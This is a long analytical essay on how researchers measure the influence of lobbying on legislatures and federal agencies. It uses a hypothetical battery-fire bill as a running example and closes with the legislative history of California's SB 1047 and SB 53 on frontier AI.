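In ten of the states the bill has a weak sponsor and a 10% chance of passing, so the battery makers ignore it. In the other ten a house fire has been in the news, and the bill has an 80% chance. The makers spend $200,000 in each of those states and cut the chance to 60%. On average, the bill passes in one of the ten states where they spent nothing and in six of the ten where they lobbied. The makers' $2 million stopped two laws, but a researcher who compared the two sets of states would conclude that lobbying was useless or even harmful.

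Studies can also overstate the effect of lobbying. Groups are more likely to lobby when they expect to succeed, according to *The challenges with measuring the impact of lobbying* (2022), a literature review by Animal Ask, an organisation that researches animal welfare campaigns. If the consumer group can afford to campaign in only ten states, it will pick the ten where the bill has a good chance. If the bill then passes in six of them, the campaign will seem effective even if it changed nothing.

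Studies can similarly credit defenders of existing policy for outcomes that would have happened anyway. If the makers had sent one letter to each of the ten quiet states, nine of those bills would have died regardless, and the letters would look 90% effective. Animal Ask suspects that this explains an earlier finding that lobbying against proposals works better than lobbying for them.

How much the threat problem matters depends on why companies lobby. Lee Drutman points out in *Business of America Is Lobbying* (2012) that growth in business lobbying suggests less influence if companies are responding to government threats than if they are pushing for changes of their own. He argues that they are pushing for changes. If he is right, the threat problem affects fewer studies of business lobbying than the battery bill might suggest.

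### Allies who look like converts

Researchers who compare legislators face a similar difficulty. In one state, the makers' lobbyists visit 30 of the 100 members, and 27 of those 30 (90%) vote against the bill, compared with 28 of the other 70 (40%). If 26 of the 30 already opposed the bill, the visits changed one vote, and the gap of 50 percentage points overstates the effect of lobbying.

In *Lobbying and Legislative Representation* (2025), Serlin and You checked how often lobbyists approach natural allies in Congress. They used surveys of hundreds of thousands of people to measure voters' opinions on the environment, healthcare, immigration and trade, and a database of public statements on bills to measure interest groups' positions. Federal law doesn't require lobbyists to name the legislators they contact, so Serlin and You assumed that a group was connected to a legislator if its lobbyists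 had donated to the legislator's campaign.

Serlin and You found that members from more conservative districts heard from more conservative groups, and that more than 70% of lobbying was between a group and a district whose views were fairly close (within one standard deviation). If groups were buying votes, the pattern would be the opposite. They would concentrate on legislators who would otherwise vote against them, so conservative groups would often lobby members from liberal districts.

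They then estimated how much lobbying changed votes, allowing for each legislator's ideology and each bill's overall support. The effect was largest on healthcare votes, where a 10% increase in the number of groups lobbying a member for a bill raised the chance of a yes vote by 0.2 percentage points. At that rate, doubling the number of groups would add about 1.3 points. The effect on environmental votes was about half as large, and they could not distinguish the effect on immigration votes from zero.

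Contributions may not show which members a lobbyist contacts. If she gives money to allies but spends her time with undecided members, the study would overstate how much lobbying goes to allies. It also measures effects only on votes, and allies can do much more than vote. Serlin and You found that members who attracted more lobbying on an issue were also more effective legislators on it, with weaker evidence that they were less effective on other issues. Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists help their allies do legislative work would predict both, because staff who accept that help on one issue have less time for others. But members who attract more lobbying may be more effective simply because lobbyists seek out effective members.

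### Efforts that cancel

Lobbyists on opposite sides of a decision can cancel out each other's influence. *Competitive lobbying in the influence production process* (Egerod and Junk, 2022) describes much of lobbying as inherently competitive. Suppose the battery bill starts with a 50% chance of passing in one state. The makers alone could lower it to 35%, and the union and the consumer group could raise it to 65%. If both sides lobby, the chance stays at 50% and a study of total lobbying finds no effect, even though the chance would shift 15 points against either side if it alone stopped.

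Cancellation probably can't explain most of the weak results, though. Serlin and You found that groups lobbied a legislator for or against a bill on 19% of the votes they studied, but groups on both sides lobbied the same legislator on only 2%. Their method misses any group whose lobbyists don't make contributions, which could easily include the firefighters' union. The two sides can also cancel each other without lobbying the same legislators, if the makers win over ten members and the union wins over ten others. Kang also found little cancelling between opposing energy coalitions.

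### Success without influence

Most of the European research measures preference attainment, which is how close the final policy is to what a group wanted. Some researchers score it as yes or no, and others as a distance on a scale. The measure needs only the groups' positions and the outcome, so a small team can cover dozens of laws. But a group can get the policy it wanted without having had any influence on it.

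Suppose one state passes the battery bill but limits it to fires that injure someone. An association of fire chiefs scores 100% because it wanted exactly that, although it spent the year negotiating over pay instead of lobbying for it. The consumer group wanted every fire reported and worked on the bill for months. It might score 60%, even though the law would not have passed without the group's work.

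Dür and colleagues measured from the reversion point, so groups get no credit for a policy already in place, but this method doesn't show who caused a change. Researchers can also control for public opinion, allies and media coverage, and each control removes one kind of luck.

A group's stated position can also mislead researchers. Suppose manufacturers would prefer no law but expect to lose, so they publicly ask for a deadline of seven days instead of three. If they get it, a study that compares stated positions with outcomes would count them as complete winners and miss the influence their opponents had on what they asked for. David Lowery, a political scientist who studies interest groups, raised this problem in 2013. Asking lobbyists how much influence they had doesn't solve it, because they overestimate their own success, according to Animal Ask.

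### What the spending figures miss

Suppose the makers pay a lobbying firm a flat $10,000 a month. The firm works hard in March, when a committee takes up the bill, and does almost nothing in the autumn. The reported spending is the same in both periods, so a researcher looking for a link between spending and the bill's progress will find none.

Thieme (2024), in *(When) are lobbying expenditures a good proxy for lobbying activity?*, tested how closely spending tracks hours worked. Wisconsin requires lobbying clients to report both for each lobbyist. Across 43,817 half-yearly records from 2005 to 2018, the correlation between spending and hours for the same client and lobbyist over time was 0.72. It was 0.87 for lobbyists on the client's own staff and 0.64 for hired lobbyists, who more often charge flat fees. With yearly totals, the correlation for hired lobbyists rose to 0.72.

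Thieme concludes that spending is a reasonable proxy, a more favourable finding than many critics of these data would expect. Still, with a correlation of 0.64, changes in hours explain only about 40% of the variation in what clients pay hired lobbyists, who do most federal lobbying. Such noise makes measured effects smaller, but it is unlikely to hide a large effect completely.

Counting registered lobbyists instead of dollars misses unregistered people who bring in lobbying revenue. The abstract of *Shadow Lobbyists*, a working paper on former congressional officials who join lobbying firms without registering, reports that a firm's lobbying revenue rises by 10–20% when one arrives. That is about what a typical registered lobbyist brings in. Clients' spending reports would still include the extra fees.

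### Passage, wording and enforcement

In another state, the battery bill passes over the makers' objections, but before the final vote one of their allies gets the committee to define "fire" to include only fires that put someone in hospital. The next year's budget gives the safety agency no money for inspectors, and few companies file reports.

A researcher who recorded whether the bill passed would count this as a defeat for the makers. One who compared the text with the makers' position would count it as a partial victory, and one who counted reports five years later would say the makers had won. All three would be right about what they measured. Such differences in measurement help explain why the 98-issue study, which mostly recorded whether policy changed, found little effect of money, while the tax and earmark studies found large returns on single provisions.

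### What a null result can mean

A finding of no effect might mean that lobbyists have no influence. Lowery allows for this but, according to Animal Ask's summary of his article, also gives other explanations. Some lobbying efforts are much harder than others. Lobbying takes years, and earlier efforts affect later ones, so a study may cover the wrong period. Groups also have aims other than winning. A battery makers' trade association, for example, may fight a bill it can't stop because its members would leave if it did nothing, and its hired lobbyists may have their own reasons to keep the fight going.

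If the explanations in this list are used to dismiss every null result, no evidence could ever show that lobbying doesn't work. Some null or small results are more informative than others. The 98-issue study's comparison of richer and poorer sides was too imprecise to rule out a fairly large effect. Serlin and You's healthcare estimate is much more precise, and its upper limit implies that doubling the number of groups lobbying would add about 1.7 points. If their measure of contact is sound, lobbying by one more group seldom changes how a member of Congress votes.

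### The search for a counterfactual

Animal Ask wanted to estimate how much lobbying raises a proposal's chance of success, so that it could use the figure to choose campaigns. Its main searches returned about 4,600 results. One researcher narrowed these, along with papers found in other ways, to 74 for close reading, and 16 of those gave a success rate for lobbying.

Fourteen of the 16 were observational studies, and their success rates clustered around 50%. Animal Ask called this strange and suggested that it arises because most issues have a winner and a loser. If the firefighters' union wins and the battery makers lose, the success rate is 50% however well either side lobbied. Animal Ask therefore withheld the individual estimates so that readers would not rely on them.

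The other two studies were experiments, and one of them had no control group. That left only one study that could show what would have happened without the lobbying. In it, a researcher arranged for an anti-smoking coalition to email some New Hampshire legislators but not others. Animal Ask considered one experiment on one bill too little to generalise from, and recommended using expert judgement or skilled forecasters instead.

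The count of one is partly due to what the review looked for. Its 16 papers don't include Kang's or the earmark study, which try to estimate the same number but depend on stronger assumptions than an experiment does. Matt Lerner, who reviewed much of this research in *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*, also advised against drawing any estimate of effectiveness from it. But Andreas Dür, who worked on the EU study of preference attainment, thinks people exaggerate how hard it is to measure influence.

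A bill's chance of passing without lobbying can matter more than the lobbying. In a pilot study, Animal Ask looked at animal welfare bills in one Australian federal parliament and one state parliament. Every bill the government introduced passed, and every bill from other members failed. A group that backed only government bills would have had a perfect success rate even if its lobbying had no effect.

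### Has the gap closed?

Garlick, Junk and Brown (2025), in *How Lobbying Matters*, a review in the *Annual Review of Political Science*, argue that the gap between public suspicion of lobbying and the evidence for its influence has closed within the last decade. They credit better methods for identifying causes, better data, and attention to places other than the legislature. They describe three routes to influence:

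- **Transactions:** lobbyists exchange money for access and influence.
- **Persuasion:** lobbyists provide information that changes the positions officials take.
- **Mobilisation:** groups gain when they rally citizens or build coalitions.

Selection or luck could not have produced the result of the experiment in which congressional offices gave more meetings to known donors. The claim that lobbying makes no difference is therefore no longer tenable. The more careful claim, that spending rarely decides the outcome, is still tenable, because an effect can be real and still be as tiny as the one Kang estimated.

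Each of the other three views corresponds to one of the routes, so showing that all three routes exist doesn't settle which matters most. It also doesn't show how much influence is left after opponents respond, or how often a change in an official's position changes the law. In *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2019) wrote that one of the main unresolved problems is how to account for lobbying's effect on which policies governments choose and advance in the first place. Garlick himself wrote in *Behind closed doors*, the slides for a March 2026 talk, that "we know little about how [lobbyists] influence legislation". Researchers can still establish that lobbying works without knowing how it changes a bill.

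Supporters of the battery bill would still not know whether to spend their next $50,000 on an engineer to draft the definition of a fire or on a campaign to get constituents to write to officials. To find out, someone would have to try each on comparable officials and compare the results.

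## Technical advice against mass pressure: experiments and agency rules

Political scientists have run randomized trials of lobbying, mostly in American state legislatures. A lobbyist or campaign contacts some legislators, chosen at random, but not others, and the researchers compare what the two groups do. Random selection rules out the possibility that a difference arose because lobbyists chose to visit their friends or react to a threat. The evidence on federal agencies is weaker, because researchers have to compare the comments an agency received with the rule it then wrote.

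### Briefings from lobbyists and from staff

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments from 2016 to 2018. In each, a lobbyist gave randomly chosen legislators technical facts about a pending measure, such as what it would cost and how many people it would help. The lobbyists were doing their ordinary work, on measures that mattered to them or their clients.

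The first experiment took place in the lower house of a Southern state, where legislators have little staff and meet for about four months a year. The lobbyist was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who still attended meetings there. The researchers randomly assigned members to meet him, to get the same facts from a nonpartisan staffer for the veterans' caucus (a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs), or to meet neither. They also randomly chose which four of 16 veterans' bills each meeting would cover. They then recorded which members cosponsored each bill, meaning they publicly signed on as supporters. Cosponsoring had drawbacks, since one bill would have reduced state tax revenue and business groups opposed another.

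The other three experiments took place in a Northern state with well-paid legislators who sit all year. In the first, a private college's own lobbyist emailed a one-page research report on a budget item, either student aid or building grants. In the second, a year later, the lobbyist did the same by email and post. In the third, the president of a college trade association emailed economic forecasts in support of student aid. Legislators don't cosponsor or vote on single budget items, so the emails asked for tweets of support, and the researchers counted those.

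The adjusted difference in the table accounts for some bills being more popular than others. The standard error, in brackets, is roughly how large a difference chance alone would typically produce.

| Messenger | Support without the information | Support with it | Adjusted difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' advocate, in person, 2016 | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| Caucus staffer, in person, 2016 | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 (3.1) |
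| College lobbyist, email, 2016 | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| College lobbyist, email and post, 2017 | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
| Trade association president, email, 2018 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

None of the lobbyists made a measurable difference. The percentages in the college experiments come from very few endorsements, three against six in the first year and five against seven in the second. Each legislator got the research on one budget item and only a request to tweet on the other, so the experiments show that a page of research added little or nothing to a bare request. They could have detected a rise of ten percentage points, but probably not a rise from 3% to 5%.

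The staffer's result is less solid than the raw gap of more than 10 points suggests. The gap shrank to 4 points after adjustment, because two popular bills had by chance come up unusually often in the staffer's meetings. With a standard error of 3.1, the true effect could be anywhere from about −2 to 10 points. The difference of about five points between the staffer and the advocate is no more certain. Camp and colleagues conclude that policy information can change legislators' positions but that legislators are cautious when it comes from lobbyists, which their data suggest but don't prove.

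An earlier trial in the same legislature, with the same staffer, gives the conclusion more support. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) found that briefings raised cosponsorship by 60%, or about five percentage points from a base of nearly 10%. One briefing was critical of its bill, and legislators became less likely to cosponsor or vote for that bill, so they were responding to the content and not just to the attention. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that he held these meetings himself, on behalf of a caucus, with about 75 legislators. A researcher who prepared the material may brief better than an ordinary staffer, so other staff might get smaller effects.

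The briefings may also have influenced legislators who were not briefed. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, used two field experiments to trace how a briefing spread through the colleagues a legislator normally talks to. The journal version reports that legislators took a large share of their positions from colleagues, mostly late in the process. If so, some of the comparison group heard the staffer's facts second-hand, and a simple comparison understates the briefings' effect. A group that can brief only a few legislators should pick those whom others ask about the subject.

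The null results for lobbyists apply to a narrow kind of lobbying. The bills had already taken shape, and in three of the experiments they were on their way to the floor. The researchers also left out party leaders and, in the last experiment, holders of key committee posts, who decide what a bill contains and whether it moves. In one case they left out the leaders because the lobbyist couldn't risk leaving them uncontacted. If lobbying works by helping allies do legislative work, as Hall and Deardorff theorize, we would expect late emails to a whole chamber to achieve very little. Camp and colleagues accept that expertise may matter more while legislators are still drafting and amending, but nobody has yet run this kind of experiment at that stage.

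They also summarise an experiment by Grose, Lopez and two colleagues, *Social Lobbying* (2022), in which lobbyists did change legislators' public positions. The lobbyists spoke to legislators' staff about an education item in the budget. Legislators' public support rose by 12 points when the lobbyist took the staff member to dinner, but a meeting in the capitol building had no such effect. The experiment can't show whether the dinner worked because it lasted longer, was pleasant or was a small gift, but the setting mattered more than the facts.

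### Calls and emails from constituents

A field experiment on votes in a state legislature (Yan 2020, also summarised by Camp and colleagues) comes closest to directly comparing inside and outside lobbying. A phone call from an interest group's employee did not make legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. The employee's call was not a technical briefing, so the experiment compares two messengers more than it compares expertise with pressure.

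Two other trials tested constituents' messages alone. One, the New Hampshire email trial that Animal Ask singled out, covered 120 legislators, and the emails raised support on two important votes about smoke-free workplaces, according to *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020), a guide for campaigners. *Writing your representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the effect at 20 points.

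The other trial took place in Michigan in 2011, when a coalition wanted the state to require anti-bullying policies in its public schools. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) describes the experiment, which Bergan ran with Richard Cole. A consulting firm phoned people in the districts of randomly chosen legislators, read them a short description of the bill, and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it. The firm connected those who agreed directly to the legislator's office. Legislators were due to get 22, 33, 65 or no calls. Those due to get any calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those due to get none, regardless of their party or how safe their seat was.

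More calls did not produce a larger effect. Bergan suggests that a handful is enough because state legislators hear from constituents so rarely. But the trial was too small to settle whether more calls matter, as *Writing your representatives* points out. An equal split of its 148 legislators would put 37 in each group, and chance could easily create a nine-point gap between groups of that size. Small trials can also detect only large effects, so the effects they report tend to be too large. The true effect of a few calls is probably below 12 points, though it could still be several times what most lobbying studies find.

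Bergan expects smaller effects on publicised and polarising issues, because the anti-bullying bill got little coverage and the parties had no settled positions on it. The result gives only limited support to the view that public attention decides outcomes, since the calls worked on a little-publicised bill and only a few dozen people per district made them. Neither trial covered Congress, whose members hear from constituents far more often. Both trials measured votes, and a constituent who asks for a yes vote can help a bill pass without asking for any change to its definitions.

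Legislators may also respond to public opinion without any pressure. Butler and Nickerson, in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in 2008. They gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. The information was political, but it came from a neutral source and concerned proposals the legislators were about to vote on.

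However, *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018) reports a field experiment in which most state legislators showed little interest in learning what the public thought. Matsusaka (2025) examined 4,192 votes by legislators on 33 laws in 10 states and found that the votes matched majority opinion in the legislator's district 66% of the time. The legislator's own ideology explained the votes better than constituents' opinions did. Neither media attention nor competitive elections were reliably linked to a closer match.

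If constituents can change legislators' votes and facts can change their positions, combining the two might work better than using either alone. *Contacting your legislator?* (Bergan 2023) advises people who write to their legislators to cite their sources. None of the trials above tested an engineer or doctor briefing her own representative, so they don't show whether she would be heard as a staffer, a constituent, or a lobbyist would be.

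### What changes an agency's rule

Agency officials may have to defend a rule in court, so they have legal reasons to give facts more weight than the number of supporters. When several mass campaigns wrote to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency replied that a count of comments might indicate public interest but that it had to decide on the facts and the law. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), by Topazian, McGinty and Hearne (2024), which found that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Regulators may not always describe their own decisions accurately, and few would admit to being swayed by a form letter, so their answers need checking against the rules themselves.

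Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, did this for 12 federal rules with an economic impact of at least $100 million each. He identified 708 issues that commenters had raised, and agencies made changes on 42% of them. The rate depended on what the commenter wanted:

| Comment | Agency agreed |
|---|---|
| Request to clarify wording | 54% |
| Request for a substantive change | 38% |
| Economic argument | 29% |
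| Legal objection | 14% |

Agencies rejected requests for stricter rules (65%) slightly more often than requests for looser ones (59%). Issues raised by many commenters got longer replies than issues raised by only one, but were no more likely to lead to a change. This is evidence against the idea that agencies decide by counting comments. The 38% probably overstates commenters' influence, because Shapiro warns that agencies may propose more than they want so that they can give some of it up and seem responsive.

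A larger study, Love (2026), followed the binding text of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 to see what happens after an agency cites a comment. In Tran and colleagues' summary, about two thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the text. Agencies often cited comments that they then rejected, especially comments from well-resourced groups. Love thinks they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom over policy. The number of times an agency mentions a group therefore reflects the agency's legal caution more than the group's success. Even the remaining third of citations may include changes that officials would have made anyway.

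In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) used AI models to split 29 EPA rulemakings into 12,243 proposed obligations, such as a deadline, a threshold or a duty to report, and to match each one with the comments about it. Of the obligations that at least five commenters addressed, 69.0% changed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. Much of that gap may arise because some rulemakings both attract many comments and change a lot. Within the same rulemaking, the link between comments and change was smaller and could be due to chance. Obligations that a commenter opposed were no more likely to change than those that a commenter supported.

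Commenters addressed only 684 of the obligations. The EPA revised more than 6,000, so at least 89% of its revisions were to obligations that no comment in the data mentioned. Fan and Yao suggest that most revisions resulted from White House review, lawsuits, deadlines set by Congress and the agency's own reconsideration. However, the study may have missed some influence. More than half of all comments to the EPA consist only of an attached file, and the researchers could include only a sample of these. Many organisations send their technical arguments this way. The method also can't detect influence through meetings or phone calls with the officials who draft the rule.

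Companies put a lot of effort into those private contacts. *Corporate Lobbying of Bureaucrats* (Lowry and Volkova, 2025) tracked the 500 largest listed US companies from 1999 to 2023. Of those that lobbied Congress, 80% also lobbied agencies, about six a year on average. Companies lobbied an agency more when it began to write rules that affected them, as we would expect if they were supplying information. They also lobbied more when it was investigating them, and those that did often got off more lightly. The pattern was stronger at agencies whose staff often leave for private-sector jobs. The lighter outcomes suggest that agencies do favours as well as absorb expertise, but they don't prove that the lobbying worked, because a company with a weak case against it may find it easier to justify paying for both lobbyists and good lawyers.

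Researchers also disagree about whether businesses have an advantage when they comment on proposed rules. Yackee and Yackee (2006) found that business commenters influenced final rules and other commenters did not, though earlier studies had found little sign of such an advantage. The advantage may depend on how contentious the rule is. *Policy Influence*, by the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord, covers mainly rules that drew unusually large numbers of comments and found that business coalitions did no better than others on these rules, whereas the Yackees studied rules that drew fewer comments. Similarly, large groups in Brussels did best on issues with little public attention.

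### Form letters and the coalitions behind them

An advocacy group can get hundreds of thousands of people to send an agency the same letter. In *Lost in the Flood?* (2019), later published as a journal article, Balla and three colleagues identified 1,049 of these mass comment campaigns in 22 EPA rulemakings. The EPA responded to the vast majority of them but cited them less often than it cited other comments. The researchers also compared what each campaign wanted with what the final rule did on five points, including how many businesses it covered, how strict its limits were and when it took effect. Rules generally didn't change in the ways commenters asked, especially when the requests came from mass campaigns.

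Judge-Lord thinks it is wrong to compare the influence of form letters with that of technical comments. The Sierra Club's lawyers send the EPA a long technical comment, and its digital team collects form letters to press the agency to grant the lawyers' requests, not to give it technical information. The better comparison is therefore between what the lawyers get with the letters and what they get without them. Counting each organisation's letters as a separate campaign also exaggerates the evidence, because 40 environmental groups with the same demands are one coalition, not 40 independent tests.

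This objection is sound, and Judge-Lord tested it in *Policy Influence* by treating each coalition as a unit. His team randomly sampled 31 rules that had drawn a mass campaign and added 45 that had not. They read the comments, grouped the organisations into coalitions, and scored each coalition from −2 (the rule moved in the opposite direction) to 2 (the agency did most of what the coalition asked). In the EPA's 2015 rule on which waters federal law protects, 15 environmental organisations gathered about 944,000 comments in support of a 69-page technical submission and scored 1. On an earlier air-pollution rule, six state regulators asked only for a delay, ran no campaign and scored 2.

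The full sample gave little sign that campaigns help. Public-interest coalitions that campaigned scored about a point lower than those that didn't, after allowing for agency, president and coalition size. Campaigning probably didn't cause the lower scores, since most of the gap comes from campaigns against rules under President Trump, which the groups had little chance of stopping. Public-interest groups also have other reasons to campaign, such as recruiting members and donors. Business coalitions that campaigned scored slightly better than those that didn't, but the difference could be due to chance.

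A better test produced roughly the same result as the EPA study, with more uncertainty. The strongest predictor in Judge-Lord's data was agreement with the agency. Coalitions that supported the proposed rule scored about 1.5 points higher than those that opposed it, partly because final rules are often close to the proposal. This suggests the most valuable time to give an agency information is before it publishes anything, when there is no public record for researchers to study.

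Mass comments may still influence rules through Congress. When the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, proposed a "Do Not Call" list to stop unwanted telemarketing, its officials expected the industry's allies in Congress to block it. Thousands of people wrote in support, and officials told Judge-Lord that this "scared off" the members the industry was counting on. The next year, Congress passed a law backing the rule. But members can also stop an agency that has little public support, as they did when they forced the same commission to back down over rules for undertakers and used-car dealers, who were numerous and well connected in every district.

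Judge-Lord's statistics don't show that this happens regularly. He writes that coalitions are more successful when they mobilise more members of Congress, but in his main model each additional supportive member is associated with a gain of only 0.008 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The telemarketing case is also unusual because nearly every voter had received the annoying calls and needed no one to explain the problem.

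### Comments on AI policy

Research on AI has so far looked at who supplies evidence to agencies, not at what the agencies do with it. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. They removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also removed copies, including a set of near-identical letters from people in animation who objected to AI companies' requests for exemptions from copyright law. Companies wrote more of the remaining 2,664 comments than any other group.

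The comments don't fit the common worry that AI developers will swamp regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as companies, civil society organisations 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as companies, which relied mostly on websites. About 42% of all research articles cited were preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, and this share didn't differ reliably between types of commenter.

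Citations are a poor measure of expert information, though. A developer can tell an agency what a safety test costs or how long it takes, which is the kind of information the former EPA regulators said they valued, without citing anyone. It can also do so in a meeting. Companies put less checkable evidence on the public record, but that doesn't show they bring less knowledge. Some citations are also to the commenter's own work, and 38 commenters, including 13 civil society organisations and 10 companies, made 55% of these.

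Tran and colleagues could not test influence, because many of the 40 proposals and requests have not led to a regulation. Their data show that universities and charities can submit documented evidence to AI regulators, which is a precondition for influence. Love's study is a reason not to assume that this evidence changes rules, since an agency can cite every one of those papers in its reply and leave the text unchanged.

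### Who has to deliver the information

An outside expert who emails a report to legislators shortly before a vote should expect to change almost nothing. The same facts probably have more effect when they come from someone who works for the legislators. The direct evidence for this comes from one caucus in one state, but the lobbyists in Grose and colleagues' study also got their result through staff, and Marshall found that rapporteurs in the European Parliament check lobbyists' claims with committee officials. It makes sense for a group with a good engineer to get her onto a committee's staff, or to have her talk to the people who brief members instead of the members themselves.

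Constituents can shift a vote on a bill that few people are following without having technical knowledge, and a small number of them may be enough. They are much less useful for deciding what the bill should contain. At an agency, a messenger's standing with voters matters little unless it changes how Congress behaves. Technical content matters more, and it matters most when officials receive it before they publish a proposal and already favor the direction it supports.

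The supporters of the battery bill could therefore spend part of their $50,000 on the engineer while committee staff are still deciding what counts as a fire, and save some to organize constituents' calls in the week of the vote. They would need the engineer again when the safety agency writes its reporting rule, because the battery makers will still be involved after the constituents have stopped calling.

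## The frontier AI laws of California and New York

California and New York were the first American states to pass laws written for frontier AI, and both began with a stronger bill. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed a lighter bill, SB 53, exactly a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it, and the new text closely follows SB 53. Two states are too few to measure the effect of lobbying, but successive drafts are public, so we can see when many clauses changed and ask which of the four views fits best.

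### The veto of SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes involving the most powerful models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen them.

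Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, but the legislature passed it. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in high-risk settings, and said rules had to adapt as the technology changed.

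Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 don't explain well why he later signed SB 53. SB 53 keeps the same computing threshold, places its main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and takes no account of where a model is used. SB 1047 would have let a new board update which models the law covered, while under SB 53 a state department can only recommend such changes to the legislature. The biggest difference between the two bills is how much they require of companies. Newsom's veto message also mentions that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California.

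The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Governor Newsom for vetoing SB 1047 and said the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber, 2024). Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, criticized the decision in a press release titled *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). If most voters did support the bill, their support was not enough to prevent the veto, perhaps because few of them cared much about it.

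### The governor's experts

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a group that would advise the state. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published the group's draft in March 2025 and its final version on 17 June. They took no position on any bill. Their main recommendations were:

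- **Transparency:** developers should publish more about their safety practices, security and testing before release.
- **Outside assessment:** independent researchers should be able to test models without fear of legal action.
- **Whistleblowers:** legislators should consider protecting employees who report dangers that break no law.
- **Incident reports:** developers should have to report incidents and users should be able to, starting with a narrow list of harms.
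- **Thresholds:** legislators should not rely on computing power alone to decide whom a law covers, and should be wary of general measures of company size.

One part of SB 53 clearly resembles the report. Bommasani and colleagues suggested judging any threshold by how early a developer can tell that the law covers it, how easy the threshold is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider nearly the same three criteria when it reviews the law's definitions each year. The July draft of the bill had the Attorney General apply these criteria and change the definition of a large developer by regulation, but the signed law dropped that power.

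Most of the other ideas predated the report. SB 1047 already included safety plans, incident reports, audits, whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the Senate passed an early version 37–0 in May, nearly three weeks before the final report. Because Newsom had commissioned the report, it probably mattered more as a reason for him to accept old ideas than as a source of new ones. The bill's sponsors seem to have understood this, since their letter of support in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) matches each main part of the bill to passages from the report. The bill's history fits Hall and Deardorff's theory that outside help works through legislators who already want the same thing.

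### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The table compares SB 1047 with the signed text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. For each change, the last column gives the closest match in the report or in objections from the companies' side. A match doesn't prove that the report or the objections caused the change.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 as signed | Closest match |
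|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Companies |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | Companies |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No requirement | Companies |
| Safety plan | Required | Required, published and binding on the developer | Neither (carried over), though the report supports it |
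| Report on each new model | None | Required | Report |
| Independent audits | Required | Optional | Companies, against the report |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may also report | Report for public reporting; neither for the deadlines |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Only employees who handle safety risks | Companies |
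| Penalties | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation | Companies |
| New state board | Yes | No | Neither, though the report favours using existing powers |
| Duties on computing providers | Yes | No | Neither |
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes, if funded | Neither (carried over) |

The penalties are not directly comparable, because SB 1047 punished developers mainly when a model caused harm or an imminent danger, while SB 53 punishes them for failures such as missing reports or breaking their own safety plans. Still, even for the cheapest model that SB 1047 covered, the maximum fine was $10 million (10% of $100 million), ten times the maximum in SB 53.

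SB 53 was stronger in July 2025 than when Newsom signed it. That month, the Assembly committee added annual audits from 2030 and a duty to tell the state when a model first crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds. The July version also required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which would let a thief run the model. According to the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), legislators removed the audits first and later moved incident reporting from the Attorney General to the Office of Emergency Services. The signed law requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury.

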